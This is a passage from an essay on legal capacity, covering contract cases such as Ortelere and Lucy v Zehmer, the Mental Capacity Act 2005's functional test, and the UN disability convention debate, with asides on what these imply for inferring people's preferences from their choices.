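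Outsiders can judge delusion cases fairly easily because they can check whether the belief is true. If the husband wanted to provide for a faithful wife and wrongly thought she was unfaithful, his deed reflects his mistake more than his wishes. The volitional limb is harder to apply because the person may have no false belief to correct.

In *Faber v. Sweet Style Manufacturing* (1963), a New York trial judge released Faber from a contract to buy vacant land because he had signed it under the compulsion of a manic-depressive psychosis and would not have signed it otherwise. Faber had been frugal and cautious, and was seeing a psychiatrist for depression. Then he stopped going, bought three expensive cars, and talked of building a 400-room hotel with a marina and golf course. After signing the land contract, he hired an architect and labourers and started digging before the sale was complete.

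Meiklejohn doubts that the facts in the opinion justify the result. A capable businessman who sizes up projects quickly and runs several at once might have done the same things. The judge's best evidence was the change in Faber's behaviour. Comparing people with their own past is sensible, but it requires choosing which period to compare against. Faber had been depressed just before the mania, which may have made him more cautious than usual.

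Some courts have refused to go this far. Five years after *Faber*, a California appeals court held in *Smalley v. Baker* that manic depression did not amount to incapacity under the state's code. A manic buyer who understood the price could therefore undo a contract in New York but not in California.

### What did the other party know?

The other party's knowledge has a different effect under each rule.

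| Rule | What the person must show about themselves | Does the other party's knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13, guardianship | That a guardian controlled their property | No |
| Section 15, cognitive limb | That they could not understand the deal | Only if the deal was fair and cancelling it would now be unjust |
| Section 15, volitional limb | That they could not act reasonably | Yes; the other party must have had reason to know |
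| Section 16, intoxication | That they could not understand the deal or act reasonably | Yes, in both cases |
| English law, mental incapacity | That they could not understand the deal | Yes; the other party must have known |

The qualification in the second row protects a seller who acted honestly. If the terms were fair and the dealer had no reason to suspect anything, the woman loses her right to cancel to the extent that undoing what has already happened would be unjust. For example, a court might make her bear the loss if she has wrecked the motorcycle.

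English judges have changed their minds more than once about contracts made by people of unsound mind. According to Brucken, Genger and colleagues (1959), in *Mental Illness and the Law of Contracts*, courts in the early seventeenth century did not let people who had recovered plead their own former insanity, on the theory that nobody should be allowed to "stultify himself". The courts had abandoned this rule by 1690. In *Molton v. Camroux* (1849), the court protected a company that had sold annuities to a man without knowing he was of unsound mind. According to Chest of Books' *Lunatics Contracts Valid In Some Cases*, an old treatise chapter, the court limited its ruling to contracts the parties had already carried out, but later English judges dropped the limit.

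The leading later case is *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892). Stone had guaranteed a loan by signing a promissory note. The jury found that he was insane when he signed it but could not agree whether the lender's agent had known. The Court of Appeal held that Stone had to prove both facts, and ordered a new trial.

In *Hart v O'Connor* (1985), an 83-year-old New Zealand farmer of unsound mind had agreed to sell land to a buyer who did not know of his condition. New Zealand's Court of Appeal set the sale aside because its terms were unfair. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, restored it. The judges held that if a seller appears sane, his contract is judged by the same standards as anyone else's, so unfair terms are not enough to undo it without unconscionable conduct by the buyer. McKendrick sees a general trend in modern law towards protecting people who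 deal in good faith.

Brucken and colleagues explain the requirement as a compromise between keeping contracts secure and protecting people who are ill. A dealer who knows about the woman's illness can wait a week or refuse the sale, so he has a weaker claim to rely on her signature than a dealer who doesn't know.

As with the two manic buyers compared earlier, the dealer's knowledge doesn't affect how well she chose. At most, it is a rough sign of how severe her illness is, since strangers are more likely to notice a serious illness, but people with serious illnesses can also seem well.

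### Mrs Ortelere's pension

The best-known case on the volitional limb is *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board*, which the New York Court of Appeals (1969) decided four to two. Grace Ortelere had taught in the city's elementary schools since 1924. In March 1964 she had a breakdown and went on leave. Her psychiatrist, Dr D'Angelo, diagnosed "involutional psychosis, melancholia type", an old name for severe depression in later middle age. He also suspected hardened arteries in the brain, which doctors later confirmed. Her husband gave up his job as an electrician, which paid $222 a week, to look after her full time.

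On 8 February 1965 she wrote to the retirement board. She was 60 and wanted to retire within days, as soon as she knew enough to choose between the maximum allowance and one of the options that paid something after her death. She asked eight precise questions, including what her average salary was, how a loan would affect her allowance, and what factor the board used to calculate a particular option. Three days later her husband took her to the board's office. He did not know why she was going, and did not ask because he was afraid she would start crying.

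She chose the maximum allowance, which paid nothing to anyone after her death, and borrowed $8,760, the most the system allowed. On 28 March she collapsed from an aneurysm, and she died ten days later. Her husband of 38 years sued to undo her choice.

According to the majority opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Defenses*, she had selected "option one" in 1958 and named her husband as beneficiary. If she had kept that option, she would have received $375 a month, and her husband would have received whatever was left of her $62,165 reserve if she died before drawing it all out. The maximum allowance was $450 a month.

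Option one therefore worked like life insurance costing $75 a month. In the first year, she would have given up $901 for about $62,000 of cover, or roughly 1.4% of the amount covered. After ten years, the same $901 a year would have bought only about $17,000 of cover, and after about fourteen years the cover would have ended. This was not obviously a good deal for a woman who was short of money and expected to live to 85, but it was a very good one for a woman who would die within two months.

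Judge Breitel, writing for the majority, accepted that she had fully understood what she was signing. He thought the cognitive test rested on nineteenth-century psychology, and that a psychosis could make a voluntary choice impossible even for someone who understood the contract. To keep the exception narrow, he required a medically classified psychosis and some notice to the other party. The board had notice because it knew or should have known about her medical leave. The majority ordered a new trial under the new standard, without deciding whether she had lacked capacity.

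Judge Jasen dissented. He thought that nobody could write such a letter without being able to understand the answers. Her choice paid $75 a month more than option one, a 20% increase for a retired couple with no other income, and the loan also suggested that they needed cash. He saw nothing to suggest that she expected to die soon. He also cited an earlier New York case in which the court presumed that a retiree who could not choose would have wanted the largest income during life.

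Each account explains the same signature on the same form.

| | What she wanted | How she decided |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Income for the couple, and for her husband if she died first | Her illness prevented a voluntary choice |
| Dissent | The most income while they were both alive | She compared the options and chose sensibly |

Her choice would also make sense if she cared very much about providing for her husband, reasoned well, and expected to outlive the fourteen years. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in general, we cannot separate a person's wants from the process that turned them into action by looking at the act alone.

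Both sides therefore looked for evidence elsewhere. The majority relied on the diagnosis, the psychiatrist's testimony that she could not make any decision, "small or large", and her dependence on her husband. It also noted that she had chosen to provide for him in 1958. The dissent relied on the letter and the loan. Both also considered the Orteleres' finances, which included a house worth $20,000, savings of $8,000 and some farmland. The majority inferred that the survivor would need her pension, while the dissent inferred that the couple needed more money at once.

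The 1958 choice is good evidence that she had wanted to provide for her husband, but by 1965 he had given up his wages, so an extra $75 a month was worth more to them. Four of the letter's eight questions were about an option that would have paid a survivor, but the beneficiary she had in mind was a woman 27 years younger than she was, probably her daughter. She had evidently considered providing for a survivor before she chose an option that wouldn't.

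Meiklejohn went back to the trial transcript and found testimony that the appeal judges did not discuss. Dr D'Angelo said that a few days after signing, she told him she thought she had made a mistake. If accurate, this is probably the most direct evidence of what she wanted. But he testified for her husband's side after her death, and severely depressed people often regret sound decisions.

D'Angelo called that conversation a lucid interval. Asked if she might have signed the form during another one, he answered, "Not the remotest possibility. She would never have signed such a document." He was treating her choice as evidence of the same illness that the husband's case relied on to discredit it. The letter is also open to doubt, because Meiklejohn raises the possibility that the daughter wrote it, although the daughter testified that she only listened when her mother talked about pensions.

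### Do verdicts follow the mind or the bargain?

Milton Green, a law professor who wrote a series of articles on incapacity in the 1940s, thought judges regularly reasoned as D'Angelo had, without admitting it. In a 1941 article, he collected the tests that courts claimed to apply and found that they were contradictory. Some courts required "understanding", others "full understanding", and others a "reasonable judgment". Even within Illinois, the standard became stricter and looser over five cases from 1866 to 1932.

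One California court had required a full understanding of one's rights, and Green remarked that hardly any party to a contract has that. The injured plaintiff in that case had accepted $217 to sign away a claim that a jury valued at $7,500. Green concluded that the official tests were "largely a matter of ritual" and that judges actually decided by a standard of behaviour they did not state.

He identified that standard in a 1944 article. As Meiklejohn summarises it, Green sorted the evidence in reported cases into four groups: odd conduct, opinions about sanity, the person's physical condition and habits, and the moral aspects of the deal. He ranked the last group highest, and within it he thought the abnormality of the transaction was "of controlling importance". Courts tended to find people competent when the bargain was fair and incompetent when it wasn't. In business, an unfair bargain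 usually meant a bad price. For gifts and wills, judges also asked whether the person had neglected his family.

Green thought judges should continue this practice but acknowledge it openly. He argued that nobody can observe another person's mind directly, and that an irrational deal is evidence of disorder, just as any other irrational act is.

He supported the claim by comparing reported cases, nearly all of them appeals. Meiklejohn objects that appeals are likely to be the most debatable disputes, while clear cases of capacity or incapacity tend to end earlier. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. People who cannot understand a deal will get worse deals on average, so unfair bargains and findings of incapacity would go together even if judges assessed mental capacity perfectly and ignored the price.

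Meiklejohn's reading of cases since 1960 supports a weaker version of Green's claim, that fairness influenced the courts but did not decide the matter. Appeal courts upheld some findings of incapacity without evidence that the deal was unfair, and reversed at least one even though the deal showed signs of unfairness. The Restatement's official comment on section 15 comes closer to Green. In that comment, the "controlling consideration" is whether a reasonably competent person might have made the same deal, when illness has affected someone's understanding without destroying it.

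Even the weaker version is a problem for anyone who wants to use verdicts as data. Suppose a developer trains a program on thousands of judgments to recognise buyers who lacked capacity. If judges inferred incapacity partly from the price, the program will learn to treat overpaying as a symptom. It will then classify the manic woman's choice as unreliable because she paid too much, and infer from this that she didn't value the motorcycle at what she paid, which is circular. The cases are also a biased sample, because people rarely sue to cancel a purchase they are happy with, so impaired people who chose well will hardly ever appear in the data.

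### A pension chosen with undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease

A learner would do better with evidence of impairment that does not depend on the disputed choice. The Massachusetts Division of Administrative Law Appeals had such evidence in *DiBella v. Quincy Ret. Bd*, decided on 26 December 2025. Bruce DiBella, a man in his seventies, had worked for the Quincy police as an animal control officer for more than forty years. In late 2023 he handled an incident with an injured raccoon badly, and the department opened a disciplinary investigation. He then developed anxiety and panic attacks, and agreed to retire.

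In June 2024 he visited the retirement board twice. An employee explained that option (a) paid the highest monthly allowance, but that if he died before receiving as much as he had contributed, the system would keep the balance. Option (b) paid a little less and refunded the balance after his death. He chose (a). Neither the board's employees nor the union member who drove him there saw any sign that he misunderstood.

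Eight days after he filed the form, a neurologist gave him a standard cognitive test, reviewed an MRI scan and diagnosed Alzheimer's disease. She later wrote that he had been unable to make informed financial decisions since 2023 or earlier. By October he was living in a memory-care facility, and his nephew asked the board to change the option, but the board refused.

The magistrate, Yakov Malkiel, reversed that decision. He preferred the neurologist's opinion to the impressions of three honest witnesses with no medical training, and found that DiBella had been unable to understand the nature and consequences of his choice. Because this was a failure of understanding, it did not matter that the board had no reason to suspect he was impaired.

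The decision follows a line of Massachusetts cases that give medical evidence unusual weight. In *Roche v. State Board of Retirement* (2000), a man chose option (a) in 1992 and died of lung cancer in 1995. A neuropsychiatrist who studied the case three years after his death concluded that the cancer had already damaged his brain in 1992, and the widow got a survivor's pension. In *Sparrow v. Demonico* (2012), a woman's family testified that she was crying and slurring her words when she reached a settlement. The state's highest court held her to it because she offered no medical evidence. Meiklejohn had found that courts elsewhere relied mainly on ordinary witnesses who described forgetfulness, confusion or erratic behaviour.

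The neurologist's diagnosis avoids the circularity in D'Angelo's testimony because she based it on a test, a scan and a medical history, months before anyone disputed the pension. But her letter covered financial decisions in general. Under a functional test like the one in England's Mental Capacity Act, the question would be whether he could understand the choice between these two options, and her letter doesn't fully settle that.

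It is even weaker evidence of what he would have chosen in good health. The Massachusetts Division of Administrative Law Appeals had to rely on other evidence for that. Malkiel noted that state law makes option (b) the default, on the assumption that most members want to avoid losing their contributions. DiBella's risk of losing his was high because of his poor health and long career. The nephew was also not asking to become the beneficiary, although he stood to inherit half of any refund under DiBella's will.

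This is a reasonable guess, but it comes mostly from other people's preferences. DiBella had no wife or children. For nearly his whole career he named nobody to receive his contributions if he died before retiring, and when he started the form in July 2023, he left the name blank. So he might well have chosen the larger allowance, which would also have helped pay for his care. He named his nephew in February 2024 and made a will in April. But according to the neurologist, he was already impaired by then, so the best direct evidence that he wanted to leave money to his nephews is open to the same doubt as the pension form.

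### Drunkenness

It is harder to undo a contract for drunkenness than for mental illness. Under section 16, the other party must have had reason to know that the person was too drunk to understand the deal or to act reasonably in relation to it. If DiBella had been drunk instead of ill, and had hidden it equally well, he would have been bound by option (a).

American law students usually learn about the subject through *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which the Supreme Court of Virginia decided in 1954. One evening in December 1952, W. O. Lucy brought a bottle of whiskey to a restaurant run by A. H. Zehmer and offered him $50,000 for his farm, for which he had offered $20,000 years earlier. The two men drank and discussed the sale at length. Zehmer then wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. Lucy offered Zehmer $5 to seal the agreement, but Zehmer refused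 the money.

When Lucy tried to complete the purchase, Zehmer replied that he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and had only been joking, to make Lucy admit that he didn't have $50,000. The trial court believed there was no contract, but the Supreme Court ordered Zehmer to sell. Zehmer remembered the evening in detail, had discussed the terms, and had changed "I" to "we" in the document so that his wife could sign too. He was clearly not too drunk to understand what he was writing. The court also rejected the joke as a defense because Lucy had reasonably taken him seriously, and it held that a person's outward words and acts count, whatever he secretly intends.

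Several reasons support a high threshold. Drinking is usually voluntary, so the drinker could have avoided the risk more easily than the seller. It also leaves little evidence a month later, with no scan or diagnosis to check, so anyone who regrets a purchase can claim to have been drunk. A lenient rule would also let drinkers keep a motorcycle if its value rose and use drunkenness to undo the purchase if it fell, which the law accepts for minors but not for drinkers.

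Earlier courts were stricter still. In his nineteenth-century *A Treatise On The Law Of Contracts*, Story explains that a drunk person once had to show that the other party had contrived to get him drunk, which amounted to proving fraud. By the time Story wrote, severe drunkenness was a defence even if the other party had not caused it.

The reasons for making drunken contracts hard to undo concern blame, proof and incentives. They would still apply after almost any experimental finding about how much alcohol damages people's choices. Courts will therefore enforce many drunken bargains that are poor evidence of what the drinker wanted.

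Zehmer's signature may have misrepresented what he wanted, although drink was probably not the main reason. If he was telling the truth about the joke, he was still planning well enough. He wrote the agreement to call Lucy's bluff, and an observer who took his signature as a wish to sell would have been wrong. His refusal of the $5 Lucy offered to bind the deal fits that story. But Lucy testified that Zehmer had verbally accepted an earlier offer of $20,000 and then backed out, so he may instead have agreed to sell and then regretted it. The court did not have to decide between these explanations, because Lucy was entitled to the farm either way.

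## How do functional tests of capacity work, and why did they displace status tests?

A court hearing a contract dispute looks back at one signature, but doctors and carers usually need to know in advance whether someone can decide about an operation or a move to a care home. Until recently, English law gave them little help. According to the Law Commission's project history, *Mental Incapacity*, the 1989 case *Re F* drew public attention to the fact that if an adult patient could not consent to treatment, nobody else could consent for her, not even a court. The Commission, which advises the government on changing the law, had already received complaints and began a review. It reported in 1995, and its recommendations became the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

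### Why the Law Commission rejected status and outcome tests

Baroness Hale quoted the 1995 report's main reasons in the House of Lords' *R v C* (2009), a criminal appeal about whether a mentally ill woman had been able to refuse sex. Hale had worked on the project as a Law Commissioner under her earlier name, Brenda Hoggett.

The report called the status approach "quite out of tune" with the aim of letting people make every decision they can. Hale's example was the Sexual Offences Act 1956, which made it a crime for a man to have sex outside marriage with a "defective", meaning a woman with severely impaired intelligence and social functioning. The rule denied a sex life to some women who could make a real choice about a partner, but did not cover women with other mental disorders who could not make such a choice. A diagnosis is only loosely related to the ability to make a particular decision,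 so a test based on diagnosis will make both kinds of mistake.

The report objected that outcome tests penalise individuality and demand conformity. According to The Small Places' *What is mental capacity?* (2011), a blog post on the history of the concept, many respondents to the Commission's consultation thought doctors were already finding patients incapable for refusing the treatment they were offered.

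The Law Commission had described a less obvious version of this in 1991, drawing on American research from the 1970s. A doctor can set an easy test of mental ability for a patient who accepts a promising treatment and a hard one for a patient who refuses it, so the patient's decision determines which test he has to pass.

The Commission recommended the functional approach, which can recognise partial capacity and capacity that comes and goes. But it accepted that understanding a decision might not be enough for capacity. Its examples were someone with anorexia who always decides not to eat, and someone whose disability leaves them unable to resist a stronger person's wishes. Judge Breitel had recognised the same limitation in the cognitive test when he considered Mrs Ortelere's pension.

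### The Mental Capacity Act test

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* opens with a presumption that a person has capacity. Anyone who claims otherwise has to prove incapacity on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision until all practicable steps to help them make it have failed, and an unwise decision is not enough by itself to show incapacity.

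Under section 3, people cannot make a decision for themselves if they are unable to do any one of these things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means.

The requirements are fairly generous. The information can be explained in simple language or pictures, and the person only has to remember it long enough to decide. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* add that someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, can communicate by blinking.

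In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court explained how to apply the test. JB was an autistic man who wanted sexual relationships with women, and the evidence suggested that he did not properly understand that a partner had to consent. The court said that judges should first identify the decision, and then the information relevant to it, including the foreseeable consequences of each option and of not deciding. They should then ask whether the person can make the decision and, only if not, whether an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause.

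The Act's code of practice had put the impairment first. The court's sequence is better because an assessor who starts from a diagnosis of dementia may expect confusion before asking the person anything.

The court also barred assessors from requiring someone with a disability to foresee more consequences, or analyse them more finely, than other people do when making the same decision. But the more serious the possible consequences, the more important it is that the person understands them. This resembles the sliding standard the Commission described, except that it depends on what is at stake in the decision, regardless of which option the person prefers.

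JB's lawyer argued that his wish to start a sexual relationship was a desire, not a decision. The court replied that a desire leads to a decision about whether to act on it. The question was whether JB understood a fact about the other person, which mattered partly because he might harm her. Nobody doubted what he wanted, and a finding that he lacked capacity for that reason would hardly weaken the evidence of his desire.

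### Lunch and a house

Suppose Margaret, who is 80 and has moderate dementia, wants to buy lunch and sell her house on the same day.

| | Buying lunch | Selling the house |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | What the food is and roughly what it costs | Roughly what the house is worth, that she will have to leave it, where she could live, and what happens if she keeps it |
| Understand | Yes, with a picture menu | Partly; she knows a buyer will pay her but not that she will have to move |
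| Retain | Yes, for the minute she needs | No; she loses track of one option while hearing about the next |
| Use or weigh | Yes; she picks soup because bread hurts her teeth | No; she cannot compare moving with staying |
| Communicate | Yes; she points at the soup | Yes; she says "sell it" |

She has capacity to buy lunch. She probably lacks it for the sale, but an assessor should not conclude that from one conversation. She might do better in the morning, at home, with photographs of the flat she would move to. If that fails too and her dementia is the cause, somebody else has to make the decision in her best interests, and must consider her wishes and feelings. (The legal effect of such wishes was at issue in the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026).)

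The test has little bearing on whether a sale she has already signed is binding. The old contract rule still applies, so a buyer who did not know about her condition can usually enforce it.

Some of what she says about the house is still informative, even though she lacks the capacity to decide whether to sell it. If she complains about the stairs every day, that is decent evidence that she would like to live without them. But she cannot weigh that preference together with the price, the alternatives and the consequences. As with minors, a system that used one rationality parameter for all her choices would give either too much weight to her decision to sell or too little to her choice of soup.

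### Why a diagnosis still matters

Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people lack capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain is the reason they cannot decide. This requirement keeps an element of status in the functional test. A diagnosis alone is not enough to establish incapacity, but a person without any impairment cannot lack capacity under the Act, even if they fail the rest of the test.

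This requirement was decisive in *York City Council v C* (2013). A woman with a learning disability wanted to live with her husband, who had been in prison for serious sexual offences and whom she believed to be innocent. The trial judge found that she could not weigh the risk he posed. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because the evidence did not show that her disability was the cause. Many wives without a disability also refuse to believe that their husbands are guilty, and courts are not asked to assess their capacity.

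According to The Small Places, the Law Commission kept the diagnostic threshold partly to avoid covering large numbers of people who make unusual or unwise decisions. It also thought the functional test was too hard to define and apply to be used alone. Critics had told the Commission that a diagnostic threshold would stigmatise people, encourage assessors to judge by status, and add nothing to the legal and moral question.

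Alcohol can satisfy the requirement, since the impairment may be temporary and the code of practice lists the effects of drink and drugs as examples. A man too drunk to follow an explanation of an operation may lack capacity to agree to it, though he will probably regain it by the next morning. Someone equally unable to think clearly because he has just fallen in love still has capacity, because being in love does not count as an impairment.

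The distinction makes sense as a way to limit interference in people's lives, but much less sense as a rule about evidence. If two buyers both think their 4,000 dollars is a refundable deposit, one because of dementia and the other because she skimmed the contract, their signatures are equally poor evidence that they would pay that price. The cause still helps predict future choices, since the buyer who skimmed may read her next contract more carefully, while the buyer with dementia will probably misunderstand the next one too.

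### How "use or weigh" can bring back the outcome test

In *Re C* (1994), a man with schizophrenia who believed he was a great doctor refused to have his gangrenous foot amputated, though his doctors thought he might die without the operation. The judge found that C understood the treatment information and could weigh it, and that his delusions had not caused his refusal. In *NHS Trust v T* (2004), a woman with a history of self-harm refused a blood transfusion. She knew she might die, but she believed her blood was evil and would contaminate the new blood, leaving her with more evil blood. The judge held that she could not use and weigh the information.

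Both patients knew what the doctors proposed and what might happen if they refused. The judges distinguished the cases by the role delusion played in each refusal. The distinction is defensible, but it requires judging which beliefs are symptoms. As The Small Places points out, a refusal based on a recognised religion would normally pass the test, even if the doctors thought the belief was false, because the belief does not come from an impairment.

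Sam Boyle, in *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity*, argues that assessors cannot avoid considering the outcome of a person's decision. He borrows an example from the philosopher Natalie Banner. Someone warns a man at a crossing that a lorry is running the red lights. The man seems to understand, and then steps in front of it. Banner would infer that he had failed to use the warning, but only because she assumes that he wants to live; if he wanted to die, he used the warning to achieve that.

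An assessor can test whether the man at Mill's bridge understands the warning by asking him to repeat it in his own words. To test whether he weighed it properly, the assessor needs some idea of what he wants, which is what a preference learner is trying to find out. The part of the legal test that comes closest to identifying mistaken choices therefore requires some prior knowledge of the person's preferences. This is the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

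Boyle identifies a second way outcomes matter. Doctors tend to assume that patients who accept treatment have capacity, and to assess those who refuse. Two patients with the same mental abilities can end up with different legal capacity because only the one who refused had to take the test. Rewording the test would not fix this.

The Act does not clearly exclude outcomes either. It forbids a finding of incapacity "merely" because a decision is unwise, so an unwise decision could still count as one piece of evidence. In *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), the judge went further and called the outcome irrelevant. Boyle thinks this was a mistake, because earlier appeal decisions treated a strange choice as possible evidence of incapacity and no court has overruled them. He is probably right, but the assessor needs to ask whether a choice is unusual for this person or only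 by most people's standards.

The judge did ask that in practice. C had attempted suicide and then refused the dialysis that could have saved her life. Doctors said a personality disorder prevented her from weighing her prospects. But one of her daughters told the court that C had always cared about looks, money and what she called her "sparkly" lifestyle, and did not want to grow old. Her refusal made sense given those values, and the judge found that she had capacity. This method works only if someone knows what the person valued before and can tell a change of mind from a symptom.

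### Gillick competence

Children under 16 also face a functional test, which developed separately. In 1980 the British health department told doctors that in exceptional cases they could give contraceptives to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had several daughters under 16, challenged the guidance and lost in the House of Lords in 1985, by three votes to two. Lord Scarman said that parents' right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind on the matter.

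Doctors now call this Gillick competence. It depends on the decision as well as the child, so a 12-year-old may be able to agree to stitches but not to heart surgery. Unlike adults under the Mental Capacity Act, children under 16 are not presumed competent, and ordinary immaturity is enough for them to fail the test.

Age matters even for minors who pass a functional test. In *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a court could order treatment for a 16-year-old girl with anorexia against her wishes, whether or not she was competent to decide. A competent minor's consent can be enough for a doctor to treat her, but a court can override her refusal. There is no reason to think her refusals are worse evidence of what she wants than her consents.

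Judges have also been tempted to go back from the functional test to age bands. In 2020 the High Court said in *Bell v Tavistock* that a child of 13 or under was very unlikely to be competent to consent to puberty blockers, drugs that suspend puberty. The Court of Appeal set that guidance aside a year later because it thought doctors should assess each patient. The prediction might have been right for most 13-year-olds, but it would also have influenced how the exceptions were assessed.

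### Capacity to make a will

Wills still have a test of their own. In *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870), the court upheld the will of a man who believed that evil spirits were persecuting him, because the delusion had not affected what he left to whom. Under that case, people making a will must understand what a will does, roughly what they own, and whose claims they ought to consider, and no delusion may distort their choices. The word "ought" makes the test partly moral. Milton Green noticed American judges asking whether the person had neglected his family.

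Legal Futures' *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law* reports that English law currently has two tests of capacity to make a will, this one and the Mental Capacity Act's. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) summarises a review that would leave only the Act's test. The code of practice would explain the elements of the older test so that judges could still use 150 years of cases.

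The presumption of capacity would apply too, according to Withers' *Modernising wills*, a law firm's summary of the proposals. This could change results, because the people relying on a will currently have to prove capacity if there is real doubt about it. Under the presumption, the challengers would have to prove incapacity, which is difficult when the person is dead and nobody assessed her.

The Commission would also lower the minimum age for making a will from 18 to 16. A court could authorise a will for a younger child who was competent, had substantial assets and might not live to 16. The status test would remain, with a functional exception for the children it would harm most. The minister Sarah Sackman welcomed the review in a Commons exchange on 30 June 2026 (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*), but the government had not yet legislated.

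### Do assessors agree?

The main advantage of a status test is that everyone who applies it gets the same answer. A functional test loses that consistency, and Daniel Marson and colleagues (1997) measured how much. They asked five physicians, all experienced in judging competence, to watch videotaped interviews with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people, and to judge whether each person was competent to consent to medical treatment.

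They agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people, but only 56% of the time about the patients. Researchers usually correct such figures for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa for the patients was 0.14, which implies that the physicians would have agreed about 49% of the time by chance alone. The physicians had watched the same tapes, so they must have disagreed because they noticed different things or had different standards, not because the patients had changed.

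A later study by Marson's group, published in 2000, suggests that physicians agree more when they apply the same legal standards. This time the physicians first judged each patient against several specific standards, such as understanding the treatment or giving rational reasons, and then gave their own overall view. Agreement on those overall views rose to a kappa of about 0.5. The improvement is large, but the patients were different from those in the earlier study, so the instructions may not explain all of it.

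Ruth Cairns and colleagues (2005) found still higher agreement in a study of 55 psychiatric inpatients in London. Two interviewers separately assessed each patient, using a structured interview about the patient's own treatment, and reached a kappa of 0.82. Unlike most doctors and social workers who assess the same person, the interviewers shared a method and had been working together. A psychiatric ward also contains more clear cases than a group of people with mild Alzheimer's disease, and clear cases raise agreement. The two results are compatible, because trained assessors can apply a functional test consistently to most people, while untrained ones may be close to guessing in borderline cases, where the test matters most.

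High agreement would not prove that the assessors were right. Two interviewers who shared a view of what a sensible patient should care about would agree very often, including when both were wrong.

### Is a functional test discriminatory?

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty published its interpretation, General Comment No. 1, in which it rejected functional tests along with status and outcome tests.

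The committee objected to functional tests because authorities apply them mainly to disabled people, and because using them means assuming that someone can "accurately assess the inner-workings of the human mind" and then denying a basic right to anyone who fails. It wants countries to replace substitute decision-making, where someone else decides for the person, with supported decision-making, where the person decides with help. If serious efforts to find out what the person wants fail, the committee says others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests.

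According to Peter Bartlett's *Towards the Next Generation of Law* (2022), the idea that capacity law might be inherently discriminatory developed entirely after the Law Commission's 1995 report. The Commission had seen the functional test as the remedy for discrimination based on status.

Marson's results lend some support to the committee's second reason. But the committee's solution also requires people to judge what is in someone else's mind. Someone has to look at what a woman with advanced dementia says, does and used to do, and decide what she most likely wants. Instead of judging whether her choice counts, they have to judge what she prefers, which is also hard, and a system that learns preferences has to make the same judgment.

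In 2014, the Essex Autonomy Project, a research group at the University of Essex, assessed whether the English Act complied with the Convention. It agreed with part of the criticism. The group thought the impairment requirement discriminates because it allows others to override disabled people in circumstances where they could not override anyone else. It also thought the Act's best-interests rules gave too little protection to people's wishes.

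The Essex group did not accept that a functional test is discriminatory in itself. Such a test may affect disabled people more often, but human rights law generally allows unequal effects that have a legitimate purpose and an objective, reasonable justification. The group also relied on Article 12, which requires safeguards for measures relating to legal capacity, including the shortest possible duration and review by an independent body. These safeguards are easiest to explain if the treaty allows some restrictions. The committee replies that they apply to support. Both readings are possible, but the Essex reading better explains the time limit, since a person who benefits from support might need it for life.

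Most reformers in English-speaking countries have sided with Essex on the main point. Boyle cites a 2018 review which found that every law reform body in these countries that had considered the question had kept some substitute decision-making, based on a test of capacity. New Zealand seems likely to do the same. *Law Commission welcomes Government response to review of adult decision-making capacity law* (2026) describes a proposed Act that would put more emphasis on support but still let representatives make some decisions, guided by the person's rights, wishes and values.

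Other countries have gone further.

| Country | What changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | A 2015 Act, in force since April 2023, ended adult wardship and created formal assistants and co-decision-makers | A functional test, without an impairment requirement; courts can appoint a representative |
| Peru | A 2018 decree ended guardianship based on disability | Courts can appoint supporters for people who cannot express their will; the Civil Code still restricts habitual drunkards and spendthrifts |
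| Colombia | A 2019 law presumes that all disabled adults have full legal capacity | Courts can order support, and in exceptional cases a supporter can act for the person |
| Spain | A 2021 law ended judicial declarations of incapacity | Courts can appoint a supporter, called a curator, who may represent the person in exceptional cases |

Ireland's version keeps the functional test but removes the status element that Essex criticised. Peru's reform went furthest for people with mental disabilities, but it kept the old status rules for drinkers.

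Spain's Supreme Court had to apply the new law within days. A man with a hoarding disorder had filled his home with rubbish, and his neighbours complained. He did not want help, but the court approved a supporter for him, reasoning that his disorder prevented him from seeing that he needed one. Courts can no longer declare anyone incapable under the new law, but this court had in effect found that he could not use or weigh information about his own condition.

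Support raises a further difficulty because the supporter also has preferences. The Small Places compares two English cases involving mothers and their adult children. In *V v R* (2011), a young woman with a brain injury was suing over a road accident. Her mother testified that she would really be making any important decisions for her daughter, and the judge held that the daughter had capacity because she had her mother's help. In *A Primary Care Trust v P* (2009), a man with epilepsy and a mild learning disability agreed with his mother about everything important and wanted to go on living with her. The judge could not tell whose views the man was expressing, and held that he lacked capacity.

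According to the blog, the judges approved of one mother's influence and not the other's, which would be another outcome test. The judges may have had better grounds for treating the cases differently, since the man could not imagine disagreeing with his mother, while the daughter mainly needed help with concentration and impulsive decisions. Yet the mother's wishes had shaped the decision in both cases, and an observer who recorded only what the son or daughter chose could not tell the two cases apart.

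## Does a choice made without capacity still count as evidence of what the person wants?

If Margaret, the woman with moderate dementia, lacks the capacity to sell her house, her "sell it" does not settle the matter. Under section 4(6) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, whoever decides for her must consider, as far as they can reasonably find out:

- her past and present wishes and feelings, and especially anything relevant she wrote down while she had capacity
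- the beliefs and values that would probably influence her decision if she had capacity
- anything else she would probably take into account if she could.

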